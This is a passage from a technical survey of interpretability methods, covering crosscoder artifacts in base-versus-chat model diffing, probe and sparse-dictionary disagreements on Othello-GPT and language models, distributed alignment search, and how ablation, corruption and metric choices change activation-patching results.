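with the sums taken over tokens. Fitting the chat model's activations in the same way gives β_chat, and the ratio β_base/β_chat should be near 0 for a chat-specific latent and near 1 for one equally present in both. In the shrinkage example, β_base is 0.5 and β_chat is about 1.67, so the ratio is 0.3. Shrinkage of the chat decoder affects both values equally and cancels out, which is why the test recovers the true relative strength.

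To tell the two failures apart, the researchers fitted the latent to two other targets. The error ratio uses what the crosscoder's other latents fail to reconstruct, where a concept lost to shrinkage should appear. The reconstruction ratio uses the crosscoder's reconstruction, where a concept represented by other base latents should appear. In idealised cases, the values are:

| Case | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio |
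|---|---|---|
| Chat-specific concept | 0 | 0 |
| Shrinkage, as in the example | 0.3 | 0 |
| Shared concept split completely in two | 0 | 1 |
| Ordinary shared latent | 1 | 1 |

Minder and colleagues accept a chat-only latent as chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. The shrunken latent in the example fails the error check.

These ratios combine strength with frequency. A value of 0.3 could mean that the base model represents the concept at 30% strength on every token where the latent is active, or at full strength on 30% of those tokens. The test also measures only along the chat model's direction. If fine-tuning had moved a concept to a new direction, the latent could pass the test even though the base model represented the same concept along a different direction.

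### The test on Gemma 2 2B

Minder and colleagues trained two crosscoders on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, each with 73,728 latents and an L0 of about 100. One used the L1 penalty, and the other used BatchTopK, which keeps the strongest latent activations across a batch of tokens so that k are active per token on average. BatchTopK does not penalise decoder length, so it does not push a useful base direction to zero. It also discourages decoupling, because the number of active latents is limited and a split concept uses two where a shared latent would use one.

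The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only latents, of which the researchers counted 2,132 (67%) as false because they had a ratio above 0.6. Only 982, fewer than a third, had both ratios below 0.6, and just 13 had both below 0.2. Many of the chat-only latents had reconstruction ratios as high as those of ordinary shared latents, a sign of decoupling, and some had error ratios of up to about 0.5, a sign of shrinkage.

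The BatchTopK crosscoder had 134 chat-only latents, and only one of them was false. It also found more latents strongly specific to the chat model, with 301 having both ratios below 0.2. Many of these scored below the 0.9 cut-off, so even with BatchTopK the score is better for ranking latents than for counting them.

A causal experiment tested whether the chat-specific latents affected behaviour. It added the contributions of chosen latents to the base model's activation and passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. It then compared the resulting predictions with the chat model's own using KL divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions. Using all latents closed 59% of the gap over full responses and 78% over the first nine scored tokens, with almost no difference between the two crosscoders.

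The relative-norm score picked out the latents responsible in the BatchTopK crosscoder but not in the L1 crosscoder. The researchers ranked 3,176 latents from each crosscoder by this score and compared the top and bottom halves. With BatchTopK, the top half closed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens, while the bottom half closed 6%. With L1, the top half did no better than the bottom half, and sometimes worse. But when the researchers ranked the L1 latents by Latent Scaling instead, the best half nearly matched the BatchTopK result. The L1 crosscoder had therefore captured the difference between the models about as well as the BatchTopK crosscoder had.

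The diagnosis is convincing because both failures follow from the loss, and each implies where the missing concept should be. The researchers found it there by fitting activations and reconstruction errors, without using the score in question. They then replaced the sparsity rule while keeping the models, layer, width and L0 the same, and nearly all the false latents disappeared. The crosscoders also differed in initial decoder length, because each needed a different one to train well, but that difference alone would not explain the pattern of errors.

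### How far the diagnosis extends

The same problem appeared in four other comparisons by Minder and colleagues, including a medical model and a model trained for reasoning:

| Models compared | L1: fine-tuned-only latents | L1: false | BatchTopK: fine-tuned-only latents | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
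| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat and a medical version | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | none to check |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, before and after more training | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | none to check |

They also checked the L1 crosscoder from *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, which another group had trained on the same Gemma models. It showed signs of both failures, with even higher error ratios, so the artifact was not limited to one training run. Nobody has published the same check for the original Claude crosscoder, so its share of false latents is unknown.

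A concept that passes the checks may still have existed in the base model. The L1 crosscoder on Gemma contained 109 pairs in which a chat-only latent and a base-only latent had nearly identical directions. In some pairs, the two latents were active together, as decoupling predicts, but in 60% they were active mainly in different contexts. In those cases, fine-tuning may have changed when the model uses a concept without creating it. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a new concept from an old one with a new pattern of use.

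### What later crosscoders changed

Later studies adopted this fix. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses BatchTopK to avoid the L1 artifacts, and *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) combines BatchTopK with latents that are shared by design.

But BatchTopK has the opposite bias. A shared latent that reduces the loss by 0.6 in each model reduces it by 1.2 in total, so BatchTopK favors it over a chat-specific latent that reduces the loss by 1.0 in one model. When Minder and colleagues selected latents separately for each model, they found more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, and no more latents passed the checks. Because of this bias, the two zeros in the table could mean either that the medical and reasoning models had no strongly specific latents or that the crosscoder missed them.

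In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) argue that standard crosscoders do miss small changes from narrow fine-tuning, because these changes contribute little to reconstruction error. They kept BatchTopK but added a loss for predicting the difference between the two models' activations from the non-shared latents alone. They tested this crosscoder on ten models that researchers had deliberately altered, for instance by implanting false facts. It found latents that could induce or suppress the altered behaviour, while earlier crosscoders found none with comparable effects. Because the researchers knew what had changed in each model, this result is better evidence of sensitivity than a count of latents in an ordinary chat model.

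A simpler alternative is to train an SAE directly on h_chat − h_base, without a crosscoder. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) did this in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*. The SAE's reconstruction closed 88% of the prediction gap, compared with about 60% for the crosscoder's. The test favours this SAE, which was trained to reconstruct the same difference that the experiment adds to the base activation. Still, the crosscoder's reconstruction error closed as much of the gap as its reconstruction did, so a list of its chat-specific latents leaves out much of what changed.

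Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, instead reserved some latents for each model and fixed their output to the other model at zero. On artificial data, this recovered more of the truly model-specific concepts but generally produced more false ones. The relative-norm score cannot test whether the reserved latents are really model-specific, because the design forces them to be and the researchers decide how many there are. They therefore fitted a separate linear map between Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, used it to translate each latent's direction, and asked a language model whether steering had similar effects in both. The reserved latents transferred less well than a standard crosscoder's most model-specific ones. This is some evidence that they are specific to one model, although a concept could also fail to transfer because the linear map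 translates it badly.

Apparent sharing between models can also be an artifact. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one dictionary for four language models and compared it with an earlier method, SPARC. When all four models jointly selected the active latents, the activations of SPARC's latents were more strongly correlated across models, but joint selection makes latents active together by construction. When each model selected its latents alone, SharedSAE's latents were more strongly correlated. A crosscoder also gives both models the same activation for each latent, so a score near 0.5 does not establish that the two models use a concept on the same inputs.

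## When a probe and a dictionary disagree about whether a concept is present

Minder and colleagues caught false chat-only latents by checking the base model's own activations. A probe allows a similar check on a single model, because it reads the activations directly and doesn't depend on a latent. But because researchers train a probe to detect a concept they have chosen, it tends to find information that the model never uses. A dictionary is trained without a target concept and tends to make the opposite mistake of missing a concept that the model does use, or dividing it among several latents.

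### What a probe's accuracy includes

A probe may predict a label because the activations make the label easy to read, because the probe works it out from other information in the activations, or because it has memorised its training examples. Accuracy alone does not distinguish between these. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to measure the memorisation. Alongside the real task, such as predicting each word's part of speech, they trained the probe on a control task in which every word in the vocabulary has a random but fixed label. The probe can learn these labels only by memorising words. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

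selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose a probe with a hidden layer scores 97% on the real task and 93% on the control task, while a linear probe scores 96% and 71%. The linear probe is slightly less accurate, but it is better evidence about the model because its selectivity is 25 points instead of 4.

A selective probe may still compute part of the concept itself instead of reading it from the activations. For example, a probe that is bad at memorising random labels can still compute whether two numbers are equal from activations that contain only the numbers. Researchers therefore also train the same probe on an untrained copy of the network, whose activations carry information about the input but reflect no learned computation. Neither comparison tests whether the model uses the information.

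### The Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random legal games, each written as a list of the squares played. The training data didn't include the board or the rules, yet the model's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

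To find out whether the model tracked the board, they trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty:

| Probe | Error on the untrained network | Lowest error on the trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% to 28.9% | 20.4% |
| One hidden layer | 25.4% to 26.4% | 1.7% |

The probe's hidden layer barely helped on the untrained network, so the probe was not computing the board from the list of moves by itself. Training had added something that the nonlinear probe could decode but the linear probe mostly could not. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represented the board nonlinearly.

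Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, kept the model and changed the labels. Their linear probe classified each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" relative to the player about to move. Its accuracy reached 99.6%, compared with about 75% for a linear probe with colour labels.

Some algebra shows why the labels matter so much. Let m be 1 if a square holds a disc of the player about to move, −1 if it holds an opponent's disc and 0 if it is empty. Let t be 1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. The square's colour is then m × t, with 1 for black and −1 for white. If the activations contain m and t along separate directions, no weighted sum of the two gives their product, so a linear probe cannot read the colour. A hidden layer can, because

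ReLU(m + t − 1) + ReLU(−m − t − 1)

is 1 for a black disc and 0 otherwise. This also explains the linear probe's score. About 53% of squares were empty in Li and colleagues' data. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest would be right 0.53 + 0.47/2 = 76.5% of the time, close to the 75% to 80% that the two studies measured.

So the linear probe's failure was a true result about colour that was mistaken for a result about the board. "The model keeps track of the board" holds under both probes, while "the model represents the board nonlinearly" depended on the labels. Nanda and colleagues describe this as the danger of projecting our preconceptions onto a model. Their untrained-network baseline adds little, since it was right only 34% to 37% of the time, less often than a constant answer of "empty" would have been on Li and colleagues' data. The comparison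 between the two sets of labels is more convincing because the network and the type of probe stayed the same.

Both groups then tested whether the model uses the board. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the nonlinear probe's output changed for one chosen square. They compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each illegal move predicted and each legal move missed as an error. The average number of errors fell from 2.68 without the edit to 0.12 with it. On boards that legal play can never reach, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06, which makes it unlikely that the model was recalling familiar positions. Nanda and colleagues got a similar result by adding a single "mine" or "yours" direction at every layer, which reduced the average from 2.72 errors to 0.10.

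The interventions established that information about the board affects the model's moves, which neither probe could show. Both edits worked about equally well, so they did not settle which description of the format is right. The case for "mine" and "yours" rests on its simplicity and on separate evidence, such as attention heads that attend only to one player's moves. The board is also not the whole mechanism, since from about the middle of the game the model often gets the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the one where the probe can read the complete board. Editing the board still changes the model's predictions at that stage of the game, so it may have more than one way to find a legal move.

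### Looking for the same board with a dictionary

The Othello board is a good test for dictionaries because its true state is known and the model uses it. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models* describes an earlier search that found a single accurate latent for only 33 of the 192 square states (64 squares with three possible contents each). But *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports finding, with dictionaries on Othello-GPT, every type of feature that earlier probe studies had found, including the contents of squares and which moves are legal.

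These results are compatible because the two studies counted different things. One or two latents are enough to count a type of feature as found, whereas the first search required a separate accurate latent for each state. The second study also trained dictionaries on the output of every attention and MLP layer. Latents for the contents of squares appeared mostly in the middle layers, and those for legal moves appeared in a later layer, so a search at one location could miss many of them.

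Requiring a single latent to identify a concept by itself is also strict. Suppose ten latents each respond to a different tenth of the positions in which a certain square is empty. Together they identify the empty square perfectly, but each misses 90% of cases. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models* therefore tests whether one can rebuild the whole board from the SAE, which gives credit to latents that divide a state between them.

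We can use the count of 33 to estimate how much a missing latent should change a researcher's mind. Suppose the model represents all 192 states, so the SAE misses 159 of them, or 83%. If it misses other concepts at the same rate, a missing latent is only about 1.2 times (1/0.83) as likely when the concept is absent as when it is present. A researcher who started at even odds should then be only about 55% confident that the concept is absent. The miss rate will differ for other dictionaries and concepts, and absorption is only one of several possible causes of a miss. But until someone has measured the rate, a missing latent is weak evidence that a concept is absent.

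A dictionary can still help when there are no labels. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that linear probes accurately separated legal from illegal moves in Othello-GPT. They then built a detector that needs no labels and looks for a change in the distance between activations at consecutive moves. Its AUC, the probability that it scores a random illegal move above a random legal one (0.5 for guessing), was about 0.68 on raw activations and 0.75 on the latents of the best of eight types of SAE. Only some of the eight types helped, and choosing the best one after seeing the results probably inflates the 0.75.

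### Comparisons on language models

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough comparison, covering 113 binary classification datasets. The researchers recorded the activations of Gemma 2 9B on the last token of each text. Each SAE probe was a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes. The baseline probes used the raw activations and ranged from logistic regression to a small neural network. For each dataset, the researchers chose the probe that did best on validation data and scored it on separate test data. They then measured whether adding SAE probes to the options improved the test score.

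With plenty of data, this procedure picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. The researchers expected SAEs to help more in difficult conditions, where a good set of concepts should make up for poor data. But on average, SAE probes did not improve results with as few as two training examples, with very unequal classes, or with up to half the labels flipped. They also often generalised worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed from the training texts.

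A latent can look more reliable than it is if it is tested only in English. One latent, described as "mentions of living rooms", detected the phrase "living room" in English text with an AUC of 0.99. Its AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations, and it did not respond to the French phrase. A researcher who relied on this latent could wrongly conclude that the model has no concept of a living room when processing French.

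The choice of baseline also mattered. SAE probes that used only the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. When the SAE probes could use each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text, their win rate rose to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% once the baselines could also use the whole text. An earlier report found a small advantage for SAE probes, but it pooled the raw activations in a way that works badly, which might explain its result.

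Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result in 2025 for detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. Linear probes generalised better to unfamiliar prompts than probes built on SAE latents, and the team made SAE research a lower priority.

Peng, Movva and colleagues replied to such findings in 2025 by arguing that researchers should use SAEs to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known ones. Anyone who can name a concept and collect labelled examples can train a probe directly, so comparisons on labelled datasets favour probes. Some of Kantamneni and colleagues' own results support this argument. One SAE latent led them to notice that many sentences in a well-known grammar dataset had wrong labels. Another showed them that the AI-written texts in a different dataset tended to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. They could reproduce both findings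 with logistic regression, but only after they had learned from the latents what to look for.

The argument is a good reason to keep using dictionaries for exploration, but it does not make a missing latent stronger evidence that a concept is absent. Once a dictionary has suggested a concept, researchers can test for it with a probe. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even a dictionary of the model's true features might improve probes only a little, so a dictionary's failure to outperform ordinary probes does not prove that its latents are wrong.

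Comparisons based on interventions show both kinds of bias. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) tried to push four language models towards simple topics such as coffee or chess. The logit lens was generally the most reliable method. It uses the model's own output matrix to translate activations into scores for output tokens. They attribute the probes' weaker results to spurious correlations and the SAEs' to wrong descriptions of latents. The test suited the logit lens, though, because every topic was a specific word or phrase.

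A clear description does not guarantee that a latent has much influence either. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs and ranked them on interpretability (how well descriptions predicted their latents' activations) and on how well they steered the model. The rank correlation was 0.30, so the more interpretable SAE was also better at steering in about 65% of pairs. The correlation disappeared when the researchers kept only the latents with the strongest effects on the model's predictions.

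### Supervised searches for a causal variable

Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for a subspace that a model uses in a particular way, so it combines labels with intervention. The researcher first proposes an algorithm with an intermediate variable. For a multiple-choice question, this might be the position of the correct option. DAS then takes the activations b and s from two prompts and replaces the part of b that lies in some subspace with the corresponding part of s:

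b′ = b + Rᵀ(Rs − Rb)

The rows of R are orthogonal unit vectors that span the subspace. Training adjusts R, but not the model, until the model's output after the swap matches what the algorithm predicts. If the correct option comes first in one prompt and third in the other, swapping the right subspace should make the model choose the third option. The score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps that give the predicted output on test examples.

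Mueller, Geiger and colleagues compared DAS with other methods in MIB, a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability. The table gives their results for the position of the correct answer on one multiple-choice dataset, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets:

| What the researchers swapped | Gemma 2 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| A subspace found by DAS | 77% (93%) | 77% (91%) |
| Selected coordinates of the activation | 63% (84%) | 66% (73%) |
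| Selected principal components | 52% (81%) | 53% (74%) |
| Selected SAE latents | 51% (65%) | 58% (65%) |
| The whole activation | 44% (77%) | 46% (68%) |

The methods in the benchmark's table differ mainly in the set of units available, since labelled examples also guided the selection of coordinates, components and latents. The benchmark's summary instead describes the result as supervised methods doing much better than unsupervised ones. SAE latents were worse units than the activation's own coordinates for both models and both variables on this dataset, and again on a second one. On the first dataset, swapping latents was less effective than swapping the whole activation, even at the latents' best layer. Part of the variable may have remained in the SAE's reconstruction error.

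DAS also had the most freedom to fit the test, and more freedom can produce a high score for the wrong reason. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) replaced the linear subspace with an arbitrary invertible map φ. They applied φ to the activation, swapped some of the resulting coordinates, and converted back with the inverse of φ. They proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, for any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task, some such map aligns the two.

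The most important assumption is that different inputs produce different activations. A flexible enough map can then identify the input from its activation, look up the value that the algorithm would have computed, and choose an activation that leads to the required output. The map therefore performs the computation that the researcher wanted to find in the network.

Sutter and colleagues also found this in practice, using sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". Their algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded the order of the names. Nonlinear maps aligned it perfectly with randomly initialised Pythia models of every size tested, although an untrained model cannot do the task. But on a different task with a small network, their maps stayed near 50% for one of three algorithms. The theorem guarantees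 only that a suitable map exists, so training may still fail to find it.

When the training and test sentences used different names, accuracy on the test sentences was low, which is consistent with the map having memorised names. Testing on new names or new kinds of example is therefore a useful check on DAS, much as a control task is for a probe. Restricting the map to linear subspaces also helps. For the largest model, the score for linear maps rose during training along with the model's ability. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so even they may do part of the task. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow.

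### What to conclude from each combination

In the table below, "yes" for a probe means that the probe passes a control task and clearly beats the same probe on an untrained network. "Yes" for a dictionary means that one latent, or a small group of latents, detects the concept on new and varied examples.

| Probe | Dictionary | What one can conclude | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The information is present, and the dictionary separates it out. The model may not use it. | Intervene with the probe's direction and with the latent's, and compare the effects |
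| Yes | No | The information is present. The missing latent says little about whether the model uses it. | Find where the dictionary lost the concept, then intervene with the probe's direction |
| No | Yes | The probe's labels, type or training data may not suit the concept. | Relabel the examples to fit the latent's activity, then retrain the probe |
| No | No | These instruments did not find the concept, which is evidence of absence only if they find similar concepts known to be present. | Try other labels, layers and types of probe |

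If only the probe finds the concept, one can train the same probe on the SAE's reconstruction and again on its reconstruction error. If the probe succeeds on the reconstruction, this suggests that the dictionary kept the information but spread it over several latents. If it succeeds only on the error, the dictionary left the information out. If intervening along the probe's direction then changes the model's behaviour as predicted, the model probably uses the concept and the dictionary missed it. An intervention with no effect is harder to interpret, because the model might use a different direction for the concept.

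If only the dictionary finds the concept, the first thing to check is the latent's description. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, although its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". A probe for researchers' names could have failed on the same activations even though the latent was tracking a real concept. The description can also be nearly right. In a model trained on Othello, a linear probe for the colour of the pieces succeeded once the labels were changed from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours".

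## How patching and ablation choices change the answer

When a probe and a dictionary disagree, researchers often try to resolve the disagreement by changing the model's activations and measuring the effect on its output. This tests whether the activations causally affect the output, which neither instrument can test by itself. However, which components look important can still change with the researcher's choice of replacement value, metric or prompt, or with whether the patch is applied to a clean or corrupted run.

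### The replacement value

Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero. Mean ablation replaces it with its average over a set of prompts, and resample ablation replaces it with its value on another prompt. Optimal ablation replaces it with the constant that harms the model's performance least.

Suppose component A adds 5.1 to the score of an answer on half of all prompts and 4.9 on the other half. Component B adds 1 on half of them and −1 on the other half. Both write straight to the output. The average sizes of their effects are:

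| Replacement | Component A | Component B |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 5 | 1 |
| Mean | 0.1 | 1 |
| Value from a random prompt | 0.1 | 1 |
| Value from a prompt of the other kind | 0.2 | 2 |

Zero ablation makes A look five times as important as B, while mean ablation makes B look ten times as important as A. Both results are correct, because zero ablation measures how much the output depends on the component being there, and mean ablation measures how much it depends on the part of the component's signal that varies between prompts. Patching in the value from a prompt of the other kind has twice the effect of mean ablation, because it adds the opposite signal as well as removing the original one.

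In a real network, later layers process the replacement, and a value that did not occur in training can cause additional damage. Zero can be such a value, since many components never output it. So can the mean. If a component's outputs lie on a circle, for example, their mean is at the centre, where there are no outputs. A resampled value is one that the component does produce, but it may conflict with the rest of the prompt. Optimal ablation limits the damage by using the constant that does the least harm on a chosen set of prompts. On those prompts, it can't do more harm than zero or the mean, because both are also constants.

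### A head that mattered only under zero ablation

In 2026, an independent researcher trained a TopK SAE with about 16,000 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. One latent responded to the second occurrence of a repeated word. To find out which attention head drove it, the researcher ablated heads in that layer one at a time on 2,000 prompts that each contained a repetition, and measured the change in the latent's activation:

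| Head | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |

Zero ablation suggests that head 3 drives the latent. But under mean ablation, none of the heads tested lowers the latent's activation, and the researcher concluded that the apparent circuit had disappeared.

That conclusion may go too far, because the mean came from the same prompts, all of which contained a repetition. If head 3 writes a similar "this is a repeat" signal on each prompt, the mean includes at least some of that signal and mean ablation leaves it in place, as with component A. Taking the mean from matched prompts without a repetition would help distinguish the explanations. If ablating head 3 with that mean lowered the latent's activation, head 3 would probably carry the signal. If not, the zero-ablation result would more likely be due to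 damage from an unfamiliar value. The ablation method mattered less for some links. For example, the activation of another latent, which responded to parallel phrasing, fell by about 30% under both kinds of ablation of head 6.

The researcher also compared this SAE with a Gemma Scope SAE for the same layer. As expected, the latents' index numbers did not match. The researcher then scored each latent by how much more active it was on repetition prompts than on controls, and the top 20 averaged 0.79 in one SAE and 0.78 in the other. Many SAEs with different latents could have similar averages, so the match is stronger evidence about what information the layer contains than about any particular latent.

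### Restoring, corrupting and backup components

Suppose a behaviour succeeds if either of two parts, p or q, works. As noted earlier, ablating one part then changes nothing, while restoring it alone in a damaged run is enough. If the behaviour needs both parts, the results are reversed:

| Rule | Ablate one part of an intact run | Restore one part of a damaged run |
|---|---|---|
| p OR q | No effect | Full recovery |
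| p AND q | Complete failure | No effect |

A researcher can tell the two rules apart by running both tests, but automated circuit searches often run only one. A search that prunes connections one at a time from the OR network may drop p and then have to keep q, or drop q and then have to keep p. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that small differences in the input can determine which connections a search keeps, so circuits that look different may perform the same computation.

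Backup components cause a similar problem, but they are inactive until something else fails. Suppose component c contributes 1 to the output, and a later component b contributes max(0, 1 − c), which is normally 0. If we set c to zero, b rises to 1 and the output stays the same, so the ablation shows no effect even though c normally produces the whole output. If we hold b at its original value while ablating c, the output falls by 1. The first test measures what the model would lose without c, and the second measures what c normally contributes.

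### The corrupted prompt

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* was the first systematic comparison of these choices. Zhang and Nanda restored clean activations in corrupted runs of models with up to 6 billion parameters. They corrupted prompts either by adding strong random noise to the embeddings (the initial vectors) of key tokens or by replacing those tokens with similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum".

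Earlier work that corrupted the input with noise had suggested that GPT-2 XL recalls facts mainly in its middle MLP layers. Zhang and Nanda found the same peak when they used noise, but no clear peak when they swapped tokens instead. At the peak, the effect with noise was two to five times as large as with swapped tokens. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, however, swapping tokens gave the sharper result.

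They looked for the reason in a well-studied task. Given a sentence that begins with Mary and John going to a store and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", GPT-2 small should answer "Mary". Three attention heads, the name movers, attend to the right name and copy it to the output. On clean prompts, the right name got 58% of their attention. With noise, it got 26% and the wrong name got 21%, whereas swapped tokens made the heads attend to the other name. With swapped tokens, restoring the earlier heads that direct the name movers recovered all of the original preference for the right name, but with noise it recovered only about half. So noise seems to disrupt the mechanism as well as remove the information, and the researchers recommend swapping tokens where possible.

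The choice of which tokens to swap also affects the result. Changing the second "John" revealed at most one of the three name movers, while changing the first two names revealed all three with almost every method. The two swaps trace different information because changing the second "John" affects which name is repeated, while changing the first two names affects which names the model can copy. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) accordingly advises researchers to use several sets of prompts and track how the outcome varies.

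Some studies restore several neighbouring layers at once. Zhang and Nanda found that restoring five MLP layers together in GPT-2 XL had a peak effect 1.75 times the sum of their separate effects. A peak in a plot of these results therefore reflects the combined effect of several layers and may not point to any single layer.

### The metric

A logit is the score a model gives to a possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities. The logit difference subtracts the wrong answer's logit from the right answer's. Researchers often rescale it so that 0 means the corrupted run and 1 the clean run:

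recovery = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

A component that raises the logits of all names equally has no effect on this metric. That is useful for studying how the model chooses between two names, but it doesn't mean the component does nothing.

Equal changes in logit difference can produce unequal changes in probability. If there are only two possible answers, raising the logit difference from −4 to −2 raises the right answer's probability by 10 percentage points, while raising it from 0 to 2 adds 38, so the same contribution looks nearly four times as large. Probability also can't fall below zero, so measuring it can miss components that hurt the right answer. In one of Zhang and Nanda's tests, corruption had already reduced the right name's probability to 3%. One head known to work against the right name lowered it by another 2.2 points, too little to pass their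 detection threshold. They did detect the head when they measured logit difference.

KL divergence measures how far the whole next-token distribution moves from that of the clean run. It can detect side effects that the logit difference misses, such as every name becoming improbable, but it doesn't show whether a change concerns the behaviour under study.

### Gradient approximations

Patching every component separately takes a great many runs of the model. Attribution methods estimate all the effects at once using the gradient, which gives the metric's rate of change for a small change in each activation:

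estimated change in m = ∇m · (a′ − a)

Here m is the metric, a the original activation and a′ the replacement. The estimate is exact if the metric is linear in the activation, but it can be badly wrong when the output has levelled off. For example, the output min(1, p + q) is a continuous version of the OR rule. Its gradient at p = q = 1 is zero, so the estimated effect of removing both parts is zero, although removing both lowers the output from 1 to 0.

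Some methods average the gradient over a series of activations between the two values. In this example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and 0 for the second half, so each part gets a score of 0.5. The scores add up to the correct joint effect of 1, but neither matches the effect of ablating one part alone, which is zero. Makou and colleagues also cite evidence that gradient-based scores vary a lot between inputs. These scores are useful for choosing which components to patch, but those components still have to be patched.

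### The subspace-patching illusion

Patching can also replace only part of an activation. For example, distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which subspace to swap. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that swapping a learned subspace can make a model behave as if a variable had changed, even when the model does not normally use that subspace to carry the variable.

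Their example is a network that copies its input:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 2h₂ + h₃

Nothing reads h₁, so it is disconnected. The output does read h₂, but h₂ is always zero, so it is dormant. The signal passes through h₃. If h′ is the hidden state for another input, x′, the DAS swap along a single unit vector v becomes

h_patched = h + [(h′ − h)·v]v

For x = 1 and x′ = 5, the results are:

| What is patched | New hidden state | Output |
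|---|---|---|
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Direction (1, −1, 0)/√2 | (3, −2, 1) | −3 |
| Whole state | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

Patching h₁ or h₂ alone has no effect, but patching along the direction of their sum works as well as patching h₃. This patch takes the difference in h₁ between the inputs and writes part of it into h₂, which the network never does by itself.

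Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John. They used DAS to find a direction for which name came first, once in the MLP of layer 8 and once in the residual stream after that layer. The table gives the average reduction in the model's preference for the right name, where more than 100% means that it now prefers the wrong one:

| What they patched | MLP | Residual stream |
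|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that the MLP's output matrix cancels. Patching the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the right answer. The researchers even found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, which suggests the direction reflects the geometry of the activations more than anything the MLP had learned. They recommend searching in the residual stream, which carries everything that passes between layers at a token position, and confirming the result with other evidence.

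### The reply and what remains in dispute

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". They argue that a good representation can have a large disconnected component, which later layers ignore, because nothing in training forces the used and ignored parts to be separate. They tested h₃, the direction that everyone accepts, by removing its disconnected component. The output fell from 5 to 1.8, so this test would reject h₃ too.

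The number depends on whether the remaining vector, (0, 0.4, 0.2), is rescaled. Wu and colleagues left it at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues' own code rescales it to unit length, which gives an output of 5, so h₃ passes. The illusory direction then passes too, because removing its disconnected part leaves a vector pointing the same way. The test therefore can't separate the good direction from the bad one in this network, with or without rescaling. It is more informative in GPT-2, where later layers read many dimensions and the MLP and residual directions gave very different results.

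Wu and colleagues also criticise the experiments. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They note that Makelov and colleagues' metric would count a fall in the right answer's probability from 50.5% to 50.25% as a reduction of about 50%. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to the same task, so one that shifts half of the preference is significant even if it rarely changes the answer. A second experiment, on recalling facts, trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the charge of overfitting seems fair there.

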